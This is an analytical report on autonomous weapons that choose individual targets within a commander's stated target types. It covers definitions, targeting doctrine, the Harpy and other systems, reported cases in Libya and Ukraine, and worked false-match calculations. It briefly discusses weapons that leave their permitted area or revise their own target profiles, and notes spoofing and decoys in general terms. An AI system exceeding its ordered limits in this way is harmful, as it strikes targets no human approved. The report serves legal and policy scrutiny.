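# Effective control over autonomous weapons that choose individual targets within a commander's stated target types

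## What does a commander decide when an order names a type of target?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This is close to the definitions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

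Such weapons are already in service. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. It also sees a trend towards more kinds of target and looser conditions of use.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. A program that scans drone video and flags a vehicle for an analyst applies no force. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a human must make at least one decision before the program's output can lead to a strike. Landmines are a disputed case. The ICRC counts a mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because a sensor triggers it and no human approves the victim. The U.S. Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive, and Sari sets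 them aside because a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not choose between candidates. A weapon that searches an area for vehicles of a certain kind is autonomous on either view.

### The order and its limits

A commander can use an autonomous weapon without knowing of any particular object to attack. The order then names a target type, the class of objects or persons that the weapon may attack, and the weapon finds each individual target, the particular object or person that it strikes. For example, a commander might order a weapon to destroy mobile rocket launchers in an area of 10 km by 10 km for two hours, with at most ten strikes and none within 500 m of a village. These commander's limits restrict the weapon's use by target type, area, time, number of strikes and conditions for engaging.

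The order authorises strikes only on launchers, but it does not specify which launchers to strike, or where and when to strike them within the 100 square kilometres and two hours. If fourteen launchers are in the area, the weapon could destroy any of 1,001 sets of ten without breaking the order. Which set it destroys depends on the path it searches and on where the launchers drive.

Richard Moyes distinguished autonomous weapons from older ones in *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. With a gun or an ordinary bomb, a commander applies force to a "where and when". A human judges that the intended target is at a certain place at a certain time, and the weapon needs no description of the target. An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". The human sets the area and period in which the weapon may apply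 force, and sensor readings determine exactly where and when it does so within those limits.

The target type has to be described in a form that a machine can use. The weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement and radio emissions, and the weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings it uses to recognise the target type. A profile for rocket launchers might combine the outline of a long truck carrying tubes with the heat of its engine.

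A profile rarely matches the target type exactly. In Article 36's simplest example, an anti-personnel mine's profile is a weight above 10 kg on a spring, which both a soldier and a farmer fit. An anti-vehicle mine with a 150 kg threshold has a narrower profile that excludes a farmer on foot but still includes a family car. A false match occurs when a weapon treats an object outside the target type as part of it. The opposite error is missing a real launcher because its readings differ from the profile, perhaps because the crew has covered it with netting. Narrowing the profile reduces false matches but makes missed launchers more likely.

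Designers settle much of that trade-off before a commander receives the weapon. An order to strike launchers is therefore, in practice, an order to strike anything within the limits that fits the launcher profile. For this reason, Article 36 considers it important that commanders understand everything that fits a profile, including objects they don't want to strike. A commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on engine heat has to know that civilian vehicles also fit the profile, or any estimate of the harm to civilians will be wrong.

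### Who picks the individual target

The rocket-launcher order lies between an attack on an object that a human has already chosen and an attack that nobody ordered.

| Case | What the human fixes | What the weapon fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human picks the individual target | The particular object, before launch | The final approach and point of impact | An officer sees a launcher on drone video and fires a missile at it |
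| The human picks the type and the weapon picks the individual | Target type, area, time, number of strikes, conditions | Which matching objects to strike, and when and where | The order to destroy launchers in the 10 km by 10 km area |
| The weapon acts outside its instructions | Limits that the weapon then breaks | A strike that no order covers | The weapon leaves the area and destroys something there |

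A preselected target is an object that a human has chosen before launch. A missile fired at it may use sensors to hit it more accurately, but Sari argues that the missile does not select a target, because it has no alternatives to choose between. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is one such group. A weapon that looks for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because a model is not a specific target group.

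The boundary can blur during a single attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human chose or are now looking for any target of that type. Similarly, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous when its crew fires it so that the chosen target is probably the only one in the seeker's view. Sari notes that if the crew widens the search so that the seeker may select any member of a class, the missile becomes more like a weapon that chooses the individual target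 itself.

The hard questions about control arise when the human picks the type of target and the weapon picks the individual. Sari considers this arrangement the most legally interesting, and it already exists in the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches an area for transmitting radars. He also finds the phrase "target selection" ambiguous. It can mean both the human's choice of a type and the machine's discovery of a target of that type, so that human and machine share the selection. It can also mean the discovery alone, in which case selection looks fully automatic only because the definition leaves out the human's part. The shared reading describes the rocket-launcher order better, since the commander has excluded nearly everything in the area from attack, but no human has chosen the particular launcher that the weapon destroys.

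A weapon can have a great deal of freedom and still act within its instructions. Sari considers a weapon that would run the whole targeting process itself, from finding candidates and assessing the intelligence on them to approving the attack. Sari judges this unrealistic at present, partly because a deployed weapon lacks the computing power and the access to intelligence. Such a weapon would still be obeying its order, though a very broad one, while a weapon that leaves the area set by a narrow order has failed to carry it out. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its systems to complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. It lists software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the causes of failure.

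Many writers describe the human's position by reference to a loop of decisions:

- A human is *in* the loop when the weapon can engage only what a human has approved.
- A human is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and engages by itself while a human watches and can stop it.
- A human is *off* the loop when the weapon selects and engages with nobody in a position to intervene.

The rocket-launcher order leaves no human in the loop for the individual strikes, but an operator may or may not be on the loop. How a force uses a weapon matters as much as what the weapon can do, because the same hardware can be used in more than one way. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

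### Four outcomes of one order

A commander orders by type largely to reach launchers whose positions are unknown. If the weapon finds and destroys a launcher that no human knew was there, the strike is still what the commander wanted.

The weapon might instead strike a civilian truck whose shape and heat resemble a launcher's. This false match can happen even when the weapon works properly, stays within its limits on area, time and number of strikes, and gets readings that fit the profile. The U.S. Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that hits a person or thing that neither the commander nor the operator meant to attack. Striking the truck meets that definition, but striking the unknown launcher does not, because the commander meant the weapon to hit any launcher in the area.

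In another version the launcher is real, but its crew is standing beside it with raised hands, surrendering, when the weapon strikes. The weapon has identified the launcher correctly. The law of armed conflict, as the ICRC restates it, forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, but a target profile for vehicles contains nothing about what a crew is doing. The American term fits this outcome awkwardly, because the commander intended to destroy launchers but presumably not to kill people who had surrendered.

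Finally, a navigation fault or enemy jamming might send the weapon 2 km beyond the boundary, where it destroys whatever matches its profile. Even if the object is an enemy launcher, the commander did not order this strike and may have had good reason to rule it out, such as nearby friendly troops. This is the only one of the four outcomes in which the weapon acts outside its instructions. A test of whether the weapon keeps to its area, time and number of strikes would flag this strike, but not those on the truck and the surrendering crew.

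### Two meanings of effective control

Effective control, in the practical sense, is the commander's ability to bring about the intended strikes and prevent others. Just Security criticizes people for using "effective human control", "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably when some of these terms concern technical capacity and others military policy.

Effective control over a weapon is different from effective control *over subordinates*, which is the criminal-law test for command responsibility. Under that doctrine, superiors can be guilty over crimes that their subordinates commit. Superiors have effective control over subordinates if they have the material ability to prevent or punish those crimes. This test concerns power over people, and a weapon is not a subordinate in that sense. The commander in the example may have full authority over the soldiers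 who launch the weapon, enough to forbid the launch or have them court-martialled afterwards, and still be unable to recall the weapon once its radio link fails.

Practical control is a matter of degree, and it depends first on how narrowly the commander sets the limits. Shrinking the area from 10 km by 10 km to 2 km by 2 km reduces it from 100 square kilometres to four, so the weapon can come across fewer objects. Limits on target types have a similar effect. Responding to a draft from the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, the organisation Article 36 notes in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that limiting the types of target a system can engage could leave fewer civilian vehicles that happen to fit its profile.

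Narrow limits help only if the weapon applies them reliably. If its sensors examine 200 civilian trucks during the two hours and it mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher, it will likely make about two false matches, however carefully the commander worded the order. The error rate may also be higher in combat than in peacetime trials. The ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in armed conflict, where an enemy tries to hack, spoof and deceive them.

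The commander's knowledge also has to be current. A map of civilian locations may be accurate at launch but two hours old by the last strike. Families who flee their village in trucks may stop for the night 3 km away, where the 500 m rule doesn't protect them.

The outcome then depends on whether anyone can stop the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" only if it is designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. With such a weapon, an operator who learns of the families in time can call off the attack. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon keeps searching for launchers until the two hours are up or it has made its tenth strike.

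## Which weapons choose targets within a type, and what exactly do they choose?

Armed forces usually choose a target in stages and finish most of the choosing before anyone fires. The Western military alliance NATO calls its version of this process the joint targeting cycle. In NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, the cycle has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on what to target.
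2. Staff find possible targets, collect intelligence on them and check that attacking them would be lawful.
3. Planners work out which weapons or other means suit each target.
4. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it.
5. The assigned unit plans and carries out the mission.
6. Staff assess the results, which may lead to a second strike.

Sari describes the targeting cycle as a series of filters that remove candidate targets. Suppose analysts start with 300 buildings and vehicles behind enemy lines, including a hangar where the enemy repairs rocket launchers. The first filter is political. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves broad sets of targets. If it has approved rocket forces but not the electricity supply, analysts remove the power stations. They then assess how much each remaining candidate contributes to the enemy's ability to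 fight, so the hangar ranks above the mechanics' canteen.

The hangar now goes onto a candidate list while staff compile a file on its location and function, and intelligence officers check the file's accuracy. A validation board, which takes legal advice, then decides whether the hangar is a lawful target and whether a strike would comply with the force's rules of engagement. If the hangar passes, it joins either the main target list or a restricted list, which might forbid daytime strikes because civilians work nearby. Protected objects such as hospitals go onto a no-strike list. Planners estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the commander then decides whether to put the hangar on a prioritised list that serves as a formal order to attack.

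Just before the strike, the aircrew still have to confirm that the building they see is the one in the file. NATO calls this positive identification, and it should give reasonable certainty that an object with a particular function, at a particular place, is a valid military objective. Without this step, the aircrew could bomb the building next door even if the file were accurate.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and put the intelligence staff's share of this work at roughly 85 to 90 percent. Ekelhof objects to treating target selection as a single function of a weapon, because people select targets over several phases, often without any weapon in mind. That account fits the hangar well, but it fits an order by type less well, because the staff have a file on launchers in general and none on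 the one the weapon will destroy.

### The short sequence for fleeting targets

*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) distinguishes specific targets that staff have fully investigated ("enemy vehicle X at location Y") from targets that they know only as members of a set ("enemy vehicles of a certain type"). When a target of the second kind turns up during operations, somebody has to collect the missing information quickly, because a target such as a mobile launcher may be in view for only twenty minutes.

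NATO calls this dynamic targeting and uses a compressed sequence for it: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The same filters apply, but a small team may work through them within minutes. Sari considers this sequence a closer model for autonomous weapons than the full cycle, because they mostly take over tasks near the end of that cycle. The table compares a human team that spots a launcher with a weapon whose order names only launchers.

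| Step | Human team | Weapon with an order by type |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects a possible launcher and decides whether it deserves attention | Detects candidates with its own sensors |
| Fix | Identifies the launcher and establishes its position | Compares the readings with the target profile and locates the match |
| Track | Keeps the launcher in view and watches civilian movements around it | Follows the object if there is a delay before the strike |
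| Target | Checks restrictions, estimates harm to civilians and approves this strike | Treats the match as approval, within restrictions that humans set earlier |
| Engage | Fires and monitors the strike | Strikes |
| Exploit, assess | Uses any opening the strike creates and checks the result | Leaves this mostly to humans |

The target step changes the most. In the human team, an officer with the authority to approve strikes considers a particular launcher in its current surroundings. With the autonomous weapon, humans have decided beforehand that enemy launchers are lawful targets, and the weapon determines only whether a given object is one of them. (A later section covers how this divides the legal duty to verify targets.) The weapon also takes over the seemingly trivial decision of which launcher to attack first when it finds several.

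### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes it for use against air-defence radars. Sari sets out how it works, relying largely on the manufacturer's account:

1. Before launch, the crew program the area that the Harpy will search. They do not need to know where any radar is.
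2. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while its seeker scans for radar emissions.
3. It compares the signature of each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems.
4. If an emission matches, it dives at the source without asking a human to confirm.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack.

If there are five hostile radars in the area and three of them transmit during the search, the Harpy can attack only one of those three. Which one depends on when each transmits and where the Harpy is at the time, so the enemy crews influence the choice. A crew that keeps its radar switched off is safe from the Harpy but can't use the radar against aircraft.

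Humans decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars may be attacked, compiled the library of signatures and set how close a match has to be. Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of the range for two reasons. First, the signal it recognises is also what makes the object a target, since an active air-defence radar is more or less defined by its transmissions. A long truck with a warm engine, by contrast, may or may not be a rocket launcher. Second, the Harpy attacks as soon as it has a match, so it doesn't have to track the right object for long. But the signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings, so a radar beside a clinic produces the same match as it would in an empty field.

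The longer the weapon can search, the more it may come across. Sari cites an account in which the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) cites a flight time of up to nine hours for the advanced Harpy NG.

IAI itself calls the Harpy "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), which also advertises "unmatched mission success in combat". The brochure is good evidence of what IAI built the weapon to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the Harpy has chosen its targets in war, because a seller's claim of combat success does not identify the radars it hit or any objects it hit by mistake.

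### A weapon that ranks several types of target

Sari's second configuration uses technology from the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. As the munition approaches the target area, software compares images from its camera with characteristics of the target type learned before the strike. In the standard use that Rafael describes, the pilot selects a target type and assigns each weapon a particular target before release, so the munition only has to find that target.

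That arrangement could change without a new weapon. Rafael has said the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a munition may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target. The company has also mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade.

Sari then imagines a system of this kind with a much broader task. This is a hypothetical use and not a description of how any air force employs the SPICE-250. It would work as follows:

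1. Humans order the system to search an area for two types of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, without knowing where any of them are.
2. The system detects vehicles and classifies each one against its target profiles.
3. It ranks those that qualify, using criteria that humans set in advance.
4. It shares out its strikes among them.
5. It tracks each chosen vehicle and confirms the match again before striking.

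Suppose the commander's rule is to attack air defences first, and a system with four munitions finds two air-defence vehicles and five guns. If each target gets one munition, two are left for the guns. There are ten possible pairs of guns, and the rule doesn't determine which pair the system attacks. If the rule also ranked guns by distance from the front line, nearest first, it would determine the pair as soon as the system had located the guns. The commander could then have decided the order of attack without knowing that any of the seven targets existed.

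This system does more of the selecting than the Harpy does, partly because it also ranks targets. It recognises vehicles by learned visual features that are only proxies for what makes them military, so its choices depend on how well those features identify military vehicles. It also has to track a target between detection and strike. If a self-propelled gun drives behind a building and a similar vehicle comes out the other side, the system has to determine whether it is the same one.

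Sari's last concern is learning. If the system adjusted its own profiles or match threshold, it would change what counts as a target. Rafael describes the learning as happening before the strike, which would at least give humans a chance to test the result. A system that revised its profile in flight could attack a class of objects that no commander had approved.

### Homing missiles and mines

Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions. In the use Sari describes, however, it does not choose its target, because the crew fire it at a radar they have already identified. A simpler weapon, such as a bomb that steers to fixed coordinates, cannot sense its target at all.

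The HARM and Harpy seekers work on much the same physics, and the main difference is what the crew knew at launch. HARM crews have a particular radar in mind, and the missile has only a short flight to find it. A Harpy crew may know only that the enemy probably has radars somewhere in the area. Sari cites a range of more than 300 miles for the Harpy, so its eventual target can be far from anything the crew have seen.

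Under the treaty definition that Sari uses, a mine goes off when a person or vehicle comes near it or touches it, whereas the Harpy searches for possible targets and can reject one emission and attack the next. This difference has limits, because a mine with a weight threshold also separates objects that match from objects that don't, and a Harpy that meets a single hostile radar has no other target to choose. Even then, the Harpy has had to distinguish that radar from any other transmitter in the area, and it may have travelled a long way to reach it.

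### Weapons in service

The clearest working examples of weapons that choose individual targets are defensive guns. The U.S. Navy brought the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. The operator decides to switch it on against a type of threat, such as anti-ship missiles, and the gun selects which missile to fire at.

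Not all governments call this selection. According to Sari, the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has specified. In Sari's wording of the British view, such systems cannot both detect and select a target "based on their own reasoning". By that standard the Harpy would not select targets either, since humans wrote its library. The United Kingdom reserves the word "select" for machines more independent than any yet fielded, but under either usage no person chooses the particular missile or radar.

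The Harpy is something of an exception among loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* contrasts it with many later models, whose operators supposedly authorise each strike on a target the system has designated, watch through a two-way data link and can call off the attack. In that arrangement the software proposes an individual target and a human decides whether to strike it. These accounts describe how operators are meant to use the weapons, and crews may act differently under fire.

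IAI sells the Mini Harpy with both a fully autonomous mode and a mode that keeps a human in the loop, so its presence on a battlefield would not show whether a human or the weapon chose the target of a given strike. It has a camera as well as a radar seeker, so it can also attack targets that transmit nothing.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same problem affects the best-known report of an autonomous attack. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, against retreating troops in March 2020. The panel said the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning roughly that a crew could launch it and leave it to find a target.

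If the panel is right, a weapon with this capability was used in a war. But that doesn't establish that any Kargu-2 found its own target there, because an operator could have picked the target on a video screen.

Sari also rejects some writers' stronger reading of the report, that the Kargu-2 carried out the whole targeting process itself. Even taken at face value, the panel's account does not show that the munition investigated candidates, checked the quality of intelligence or formally decided that a target was valid. At most it would make the Kargu-2, like the Harpy, a weapon that searches for objects or people of a type its users have set.

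### Drones in the war in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine use AI for a more modest purpose, mainly to overcome jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last part of the flight. Terminal guidance software can steer the drone to the target after the pilot loses contact. Trench Art reports that Ukrainian forces began using it on a large scale in 2025 on short-range quadcopters, which pilots fly by watching video from an onboard camera. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

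When a pilot has marked a vehicle and the software follows it, the vehicle is a preselected target, however good the software is at recognising it. The Kyiv Independent describes software from the Ukrainian drone maker Azhnyuk that can still recognise a target chosen by a human as it passes through shadows or treelines, where a cruder tracker that follows a patch of pixels would lose it.

Several accounts agree that this was the normal arrangement in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, concluded that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. A programmer with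 Ukraine's National Guard gave a similar description in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, listing automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking. The head of a Ukrainian drone project told Euromaidan Press that even in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, AI mainly stabilised the drones and supported their operators.

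Long-range drones are harder to classify. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. For the final approach they switch from manual to autonomous control, and software analyses live video to identify military equipment. The drone might be recognising an aircraft that planners had already chosen, which would be terminal guidance, or picking any suitable aircraft at an airfield, which would be selection within a type. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, which favours the first reading. Azhnyuk told the paper that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment was still far off.

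At least one such demonstration may have taken place in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, a Ukrainian summary of the *New Scientist* article on the test, attributes the account to the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky. The drones reportedly lost contact with their operator after entering a designated area, then searched for targets and attacked. The developers say there were destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers in the area afterwards.

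If this is accurate, the operators set an area and the drones chose individual targets within it, much as the Harpy does, except that the targets were people and vehicles. The evidence is thin because it comes from people who make drones, and wreckage in a combat zone does not show which weapon caused it or how that weapon chose its target. Syzov adds that forces have not widely adopted the technology.

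In the best-documented recent case, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and killed three civilians with its debris. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target.

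Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software on board, and that its object-recognition code was unencrypted and readable. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

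The hardware and code make the investigators' conclusion plausible, and readable code could reveal which kinds of object the drone was programmed to detect. But a drone that follows a target marked by a pilot also needs to recognise objects. The conclusion depends on whether anyone had chosen that petrol station before the drone began its final approach. The investigators say nobody had, but they belong to one side in the war. The software also may not have selected the people who died. On this account, the drone was heading for the petrol station and killed them when it hit a wall on the way.

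## How far do the commander's limits determine what is struck?

A commander's limits determine which strikes are ruled out. An order to destroy rocket launchers in a 100-square-kilometre area within two hours, for example, excludes a vast number of possible strikes. Within those limits, what is struck depends on which objects are there and how the weapon identifies them from its sensor data.

### What each limit rules out

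Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, separates operational constraints, which cover the hardware, place and time of a mission, from targeting parameters, which cover what the weapon treats as a target and how closely an object must match. The crudest constraints are the most dependable because they hold even if the weapon's software fails completely. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

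Most other limits hold only if the weapon measures something correctly, such as its own position or the outline of a truck. The table applies this to the rocket-launcher order.

| Limit | Wrong strikes it prevents | Wrong strikes it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Type: rocket launchers | Strikes on objects that look nothing like a launcher to the sensors, such as houses | Strikes on anything that fits the launcher profile, and on launchers whose crews are surrendering |
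| Area: 10 km by 10 km | Strikes beyond the boundary, if navigation works | Strikes on look-alikes inside the boundary |
| Time: two hours | Strikes on anything that arrives later | Strikes on civilians who arrive after launch but before the two hours are up |
| Number: ten strikes | The eleventh strike and all later ones | Any or all of the first ten being wrong |
| Condition: none within 500 m of a village | Strikes close to the village on the stored map | Strikes near civilians whom the map does not show |

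Some weapons also have a fail-safe. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes systems that switch themselves off, cancel the mission or self-destruct when they end up outside the situations their programming allows. This helps with faults the weapon can detect. But if an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, its readings may place it inside the permitted area when it is 2 km outside, and the fail-safe would not trigger.

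Area and time limits can also make up for a weak target profile. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors, similar to those on the Brimstone missile and an American anti-tank submunition. It can reliably distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle, because those are also heavy, loud and made of metal. Wood proposes keeping the weapon away from construction sites and farmland, or sending it at night, when enemy tanks are still deployed but farmers are unlikely to be working.

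This works only as well as the commander's information about where the bulldozers are. If a civilian crew repairs a bombed road after dark, a weapon launched at night will be over the area while the crew is working. Wood accepts that the weapon could strike such a crew and still considers it under human control. A later section examines that claim.

A force can also try to keep civilians out of the area. Armies have used fences and warning signs to keep them out of minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures proved ineffective. Article 36 points out that fences decay and that the soldiers watching them may have to flee. Clearing civilians from 100 square kilometres of enemy-held territory would be harder still.

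### From a legal category to sensor readings

The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives, but sensors cannot measure whether something is a military objective. The commander therefore replaces the legal category with a target type, such as rocket launchers. Designers then replace the target type with a target profile that the weapon can act on.

The first substitution is fairly safe for rocket launchers, which are military objectives by nature. It is much less safe for objects that become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. For example, a civilian lorry may be a lawful target if it is carrying artillery shells but not if it is carrying flour, and the weapon's sensors can give identical readings in both cases. The autonomous weapons in service mostly attack missiles, radars and warships away from civilians, so their record is weak evidence of how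 they would perform among lorries.

The second substitution can fail even for rocket launchers, and an enemy can make it fail on purpose. A wooden launcher with a heater inside may fit the profile and draw a strike. If the enemy puts it beside an occupied house, the strike may kill the people inside. An enemy can also give a military object civilian features. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, found that a physically disguised uncrewed attack boat could get past both a camera check and a radar check for the presence of a vessel.

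Weather and terrain alter sensor readings without anyone intending it. Fog, cloud and smoke obscure a camera's view. Wood adds that a tank crossing soft ground may produce hardly any seismic signal, so a weapon that requires that signal would not attack the tank.

Unfamiliar surroundings particularly affect software that has learned its target profile from example images. If every launcher in the training images stood on bare ground, the software may have learned to recognise bare ground as well as launchers. Article 36 warns that a learned profile can produce false matches with objects that don't obviously resemble the target to a human. A commander can guess that a bulldozer might pass for a tank but could not guess these matches, so somebody would have to discover them by testing the weapon on many things that are not targets.

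### A worked example

The effect of the limits is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the area contains 5 rocket launchers and 200 civilian trucks, and the weapon assesses each of them once. It recognises a launcher 90% of the time and mistakes a truck for a launcher 2% of the time. Leaving aside the cap on strikes for now:

- expected right strikes = launchers × recognition rate = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
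- expected wrong strikes = trucks × false-match rate = 200 × 0.02 = 4

These are averages over many such missions. The weapon classifies 98% of trucks correctly, yet nearly half its strikes (4 out of 8.5) hit civilian trucks, because there are forty trucks for every launcher. Engineers call this share the false discovery rate, which *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) defines as false detections divided by all detections.

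| Case | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| Main road excluded, leaving 20 trucks | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Stricter threshold, all 200 trucks | 3.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Launchers have left, 200 trucks remain | 0 | 4 | 100% |

In the second case, the commander learns that 180 of the trucks are on the main road and excludes the road from the area. Expected wrong strikes fall from 4 per mission to 0.4, although the weapon recognises targets no better than before. The commander loses no right strikes as long as no launcher is on the road. If two of the five launchers were on it, expected right strikes would drop to 2.7.

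In the third case, the commander still includes the road but requires a closer match before the weapon strikes. Suppose this cuts the false-match rate to 0.2% and the recognition rate to 70%. Wrong strikes fall as far as they did when the commander excluded the road, but the weapon strikes one fewer launcher on average. A commander who doesn't know where the trucks are might have to accept that.

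In the fourth case, the launchers drove away before the weapon arrived, perhaps because their crews expected an attack. This case is the most troubling because the commander gave the same order, with the same profile and false-match rate, but every expected strike would now hit something other than a launcher. If the weapon reports only that it struck four launchers, the mission will look like a success.

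A longer search has a similar effect when traffic keeps arriving. If 50 more trucks enter the area each hour, each hour adds one expected wrong strike (50 × 0.02), so a two-hour search that starts with 200 trucks produces an expected six wrong strikes instead of four. It produces no more right strikes unless launchers arrive too. Halving the search time would avoid one of the six wrong strikes but leave less time to find the launchers.

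### Caps and repeated errors

A cap on strikes limits the number of wrong strikes but does not make any single strike more likely to be right. In the starting case, the expected total is 8.5 strikes, so a cap of ten would rarely matter. If the commander lowers the cap to four and the weapon comes across launchers and trucks in random order, expected wrong strikes fall from four to a little under two, and expected right strikes fall from 4.5 to a little over two. Close to half the strikes are still wrong.

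Even a cap of one strike gives little protection when the launchers have left. With 200 trucks and a 2% false-match rate, there is a 98% chance that at least one truck will fit the profile, and the weapon will use its only strike on it. Article 36 argues more generally that a single-strike weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. A cap also does not limit the casualties from each strike, so ten strikes with a large warhead can do far more harm to bystanders than ten with a small one.

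Real errors may cluster on certain kinds of truck, but the calculation so far gives every truck the same chance of a false match. Suppose the software always mistakes a truck carrying drainage pipes for a launcher, and four of the 200 trucks carry pipes. The false-match rate is still 2%, but those four trucks will fit the profile every time.

This matters most when a force uses many weapons with the same software. If 30 lorries carrying pipes travel in convoy and the commander has sent 30 weapons with one strike each, the weapons could destroy the whole convoy without any exceeding its cap. Human crews can share an error too, for example after a bad briefing, but any one crew might notice the pipes. A cap on the whole group would limit the damage better than a cap on each weapon, if the weapons can keep a common count while the enemy is jamming their radio links.

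### Stricter conditions for engaging

To catch such errors, Wood suggests running several recognition programs at once, each with its own sensor and the power to block a strike. Suppose two programs each have the error rates of the starting case and make their mistakes independently. Both would accept a given truck only 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%), so expected wrong strikes would fall from 4 to 0.08. Expected right strikes would fall only to about 4, because both programs would recognise a launcher 81% of the time.

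If the second program is a copy of the first and examines the same image, it adds nothing. Real programs would probably fall somewhere between a copy and a fully independent check, since two sensors can be wrong for the same reason. Wood's bulldozer passes the radar, acoustic and seismic checks because it shares all three features with a tank. A camera would help more because it can detect the blade.

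Requiring every sensor to agree also makes missed targets more likely. Wood therefore expects commanders to adjust the requirement to the location, for instance by switching off the seismic sensor where the ground is soft and adding sensors where military and civilian vehicles mix. These settings give the commander real influence over which individual targets are struck, but each depends on a prediction about conditions the weapon has not yet encountered.

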